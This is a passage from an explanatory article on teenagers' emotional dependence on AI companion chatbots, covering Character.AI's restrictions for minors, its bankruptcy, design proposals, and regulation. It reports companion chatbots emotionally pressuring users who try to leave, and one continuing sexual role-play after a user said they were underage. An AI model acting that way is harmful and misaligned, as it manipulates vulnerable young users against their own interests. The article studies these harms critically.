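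*Attachment-awareness* means not assuming that every teenager has loving parents, good friends or access to therapy. One post was by a teenager whose parents often seemed to dislike them, and another was by someone who had started chatting after a breakup. If a teenager like this confides in a chatbot, a stock refusal may feel like one more rejection. The authors wanted chatbots to deal with immediate risks, such as self-harm, and then help the teenager find healthier ways to cope. They gave little detail about how a chatbot would do the second part.

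*Respectful empathy* means being supportive without pretending to be human. The authors were responding to teenagers who treated characters as real companions or felt guilt and grief toward them. A chatbot might point out that the user had kept working on a difficult assignment, rather than say it loves them. This is hard to combine with role-play, because a chatbot playing someone's father can't keep mentioning that it is software without spoiling the story, and the story may be what the teenager came for. A company could put the reminder elsewhere on the screen, though users may soon stop noticing it.

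*Ease of exit* has the most concrete features. It responds to posts about relapse, requests for advice on quitting and one teenager's complaint that there was always more to create. The authors suggested that conversations have natural stopping points and that users be able to save them, as video games let players save their progress before leaving. An app could also track how long people chat, check in on how they feel and let them set their own limits. Anonymous peer groups could connect teenagers with others cutting down. If the company had to remove a character, it could explain why and suggest alternatives.

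Some of these features could backfire. A saved story gives the user a reason to return, especially if it stops at an exciting point. A character that suggests calling a friend may seem so caring that the user finds it harder to leave. Peer groups would need good moderators, since teenagers who asked for help on Reddit sometimes received mockery along with advice. A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising would probably earn less if the features worked.

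Namvarpour and colleagues did not build or test a chatbot based on CARE. The posts show what some teenagers found difficult, but not whether a stopping point or a check-in would have helped. The simplest proposal, to stop chatbots from begging people to stay, probably has the best support, because the experiments with Jessie directly compared begging replies with an ordinary goodbye. But they measured only the minutes after a single conversation, not whether anyone used the app less over the following weeks.

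### Remembering users without deepening attachment

Memory is a difficult case for the framework. Namvarpour and colleagues cited a study in which users appreciated a chatbot that remembered a health complaint and asked about it later. They thought this kind of consistency made people feel more valued than flowery sympathy did. But in their September preprint, the Drexel researchers identified a shared past as one of the qualities that make a chatbot feel like a companion. Remembering a teenager's exam, breakup and favorite joke makes a character better company but also harder to give up.

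A chatbot's forgetting can also hurt people who are already attached to it. In the preprint, Namvarpour and colleagues quote one user who kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, another who wanted a character's familiar wording and emojis back, and a third who felt that a character had died when an update changed its personality. Simply turning off memory would therefore be a poor way to help existing users become less dependent.

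The researchers instead proposed letting users see, correct or delete what a chatbot remembered, transfer it to another service, or pause the relationship without losing anything. They described a "companion harness", a layer of software around the language model that would enforce these choices and check each reply before sending it. It could, for example, block a farewell in which the character claimed it would suffer.

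The harness is still a proposal, and the researchers acknowledged that owning the memories might make users more attached. They suggested comparing the same companion with and without the harness. The trial would need to include people who want to cut down their use, because a teenager who feels unable to leave a character may never use a button that erases it.

### Lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

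Character.AI restricted teenagers without waiting for such trials. In October 2024, the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The same day, the company announced changes meant to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Other families sued, claiming that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A lawsuit does not establish that the app caused a death.

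In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI's owner and six other companies to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. The inquiry covered dependence as well as dangerous content. It was a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

On October 29, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. It would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower that limit over the following weeks. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to offer them other activities with the characters, such as making videos and stories. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that they could still read their old conversations. Australia's online safety regulator,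 eSafety, also gives November 25 as the date open-ended chat ended for minors.

The company attributed the decision to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The company's chief executive called the decision "a bold step forward" and hoped other companies would follow. The lawsuits probably influenced it too, though how much is hard to judge from outside.

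The transition was most sudden for the heaviest users, who were probably the most likely to be dependent. Average use of the app had been 80 minutes a day, so a typical user might not have noticed the first limit of two hours. Someone who chatted for ten hours a day would have lost eight of them immediately, and then had less than four weeks before the chats ended altogether.

### Checking users' ages

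An age limit works only if the company can identify minors. Character.AI used its own age-detection model along with tools from outside companies such as Persona. EMARKETER reported that the company took into account the kinds of characters a person chose to talk to. If these methods were not enough, it could use face recognition or check government identification, according to TechBriefly (2025).

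Guessing someone's age from their chats is convenient but unreliable for some users. The company might mistake a 30-year-old who talks to cartoon characters for a teenager, or a 15-year-old who role-plays as a divorced detective for an adult. Identity documents are more reliable, but the company or its contractor has to handle them, and some adults have none.

Some users objected to the checks themselves. In the preprint, Namvarpour and colleagues quoted one who left an app after it put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face. This user feared hackers might get the information or somebody might identify them. Such a check can be especially worrying on a companion app because it may link a user's face to conversations they would not show anyone they know.

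### Teenagers' reactions to losing access

The 318 posts in the original Drexel study ended in April 2025, before Character.AI announced the ban, so Namvarpour and colleagues drew on other accounts of the reaction. They wrote that many teenagers had reported confusion, distress or withdrawal, and cited experts who warned that suddenly removing the chatbots could harm teenagers who relied on them every day.

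Their September preprint describes users' views on age limits in more detail. One user had managed their mental health with an app and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another believed that many teenagers used companions for comfort and creativity rather than mainly for sexual content. Some supported sensible limits for younger users and a ban on sexual material, but wanted to keep the other conversations. The preprint does not date these comments, so some may concern other apps or earlier rules.

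Other users described safeguards that were too weak. One told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, but it kept using sexual language. A company could fix that without ending every conversation, but the account helps explain why critics doubt that companies can make open-ended chat safe for minors.

Users' distress after Replika removed erotic role-play seems to have gone beyond disappointment with a product. After the change, Reddit users wrote more often about having lost their companion completely, according to De Freitas's summary of research he co-wrote. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favorite app, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. Replika officially admits only adults, so a teenager's reaction could be weaker or stronger.

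Neither set of posts can show whether the limits on Character.AI did more good than harm, because teenagers who felt better without the app had little reason to post. Distress in the first week is also weak evidence of how teenagers fared over the following six months, since some people may feel worse before they feel better.

The rule did create a useful opportunity for research. A user who turned 18 in early November 2025 could keep chatting, while one who turned 18 in January lost access for several weeks. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, so a difference in their sleep, loneliness or time with friends that winter could be due to the rule. Researchers would need reliable birth dates and would have to check which teenagers had switched to another chatbot. They would learn mainly about 17-year-olds, who may cope with losing access better than 13-year-olds would.

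Switching could make some teenagers worse off. In the farewell audit, PolyBuzz and Talkie used emotional pressure more than twice as often as Character.AI, so a teenager who moved to either app to escape Character.AI's restrictions could find the new chatbot harder to leave. The new companion might also be less satisfying. One user in the September preprint said they could recreate a character on another service but that it would not feel the same.

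### Bankruptcy and sale

All Character.AI users, including adults, nearly lost the service in 2026. The company announced on October 12, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), that it had filed for bankruptcy after "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running but warned that it would otherwise shut the platform down. In the meantime, users could download their data or delete their accounts.

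On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) valued the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and the company said the platform would continue under its new owner. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million and reported that the sale includes 21 million user accounts. State regulators were objecting ahead of a court hearing later in December.

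Even if the app stays open after the sale, the new owner could change the characters, the prices or the rules on age. A downloaded chat history would preserve what a character had written, but not the model that produced it. Companies often fail or change hands, so anyone designing an app to be easy to leave would need to plan for those events as well as for users choosing to quit.

### The arguments over a ban

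Namvarpour and colleagues argued that forcibly taking a chatbot away can cause shock instead of relief and leaves a teenager's original needs unmet. They preferred to help teenagers reduce their own use, and cited research suggesting that heavy monitoring and blocking can limit young people's ability to regulate themselves. The posts they studied give this approach some support, since many teenagers already wanted to stop and were asking how.

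But the same posts also support a ban. The most common sign of addiction was frustration with being unable to stop, and tools that depend on self-control may be least useful to teenagers who can't stop. A 15-year-old who keeps reinstalling an app might be relieved if it no longer worked for them. Some teenagers had already quit because of the content filters, so restrictions can reduce use even when users dislike them.

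Common Sense Media takes the firmer position that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It considers the risks to minors, including sexual content, dangerous advice and emotional dependence, too great for companies to manage with better settings. The farewell audit strengthens this argument by showing that some apps pressure users when they try to stop.

The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted shared some of these worries. They were concerned about constant validation, long sessions and intimate conversations with no particular purpose. They had more confidence in tools with a clear purpose that encouraged teenagers to do things in the real world.

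Others think a ban would be ineffective. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued against blanket bans and age verification. Ambrose preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Drexel authors also oppose abrupt bans but are less enthusiastic about parental supervision. Teenagers value privacy in emotional matters, and the authors warned that surveillance can destroy trust.

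OpenAI has tried restricting its product without removing teenagers from it. In August 2026, as it faced lawsuits over harm to young people, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with additional protections (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). This approach avoids a sudden loss of access, but teenagers who use ChatGPT as a companion may continue to do so. The approach's success will depend on how well the protections work in long, emotional conversations.

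Much of the disagreement concerns different groups of teenagers. The Drexel study's warning about losing access applies to those who already rely on a character, while Common Sense Media's case is strongest for those who have not yet started. A company could refuse new users under 18 and give existing ones several months to cut down, with human support for those who had used the app to cope with suicidal thoughts. This would address many of the objections to abrupt removal, but it would also keep some vulnerable teenagers on the app for longer, which would be hard to defend if their conversations were putting them in danger.

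### What the laws cover

By August 2026, American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose. California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. In October 2025, a group of U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would keep minors off AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. These three measures address dependence to different degrees.

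| Measure | Provisions on dependence | Provisions on harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | Procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm; measures against sexually explicit material for known minors |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | A ban on providing AI companions to minors | Penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide |
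| China, December 2025 draft | A reminder after two hours of continuous use; an easy way to leave; no designing services to create dependence | A ban on content that encourages suicide or self-harm, or is obscene |

California's law also lets people harmed by a violation sue the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) called for a broader legal duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to protect users instead of relying on voluntary promises. Such a duty could cover emotional dependence even if the law did not list every tactic that encourages it, but courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable.

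California's law offers little protection against dependence. The average Character.AI user would never chat long enough to see the three-hour reminder. Someone who chatted for ten hours without a break would see it three times and could ignore it each time. The law also has no specific rule about what a chatbot may do when a user says goodbye, whereas the Chinese draft requires emotional companionship services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. A character that replied to "I'm heading off now" by grabbing the user's arm would break the Chinese rule.
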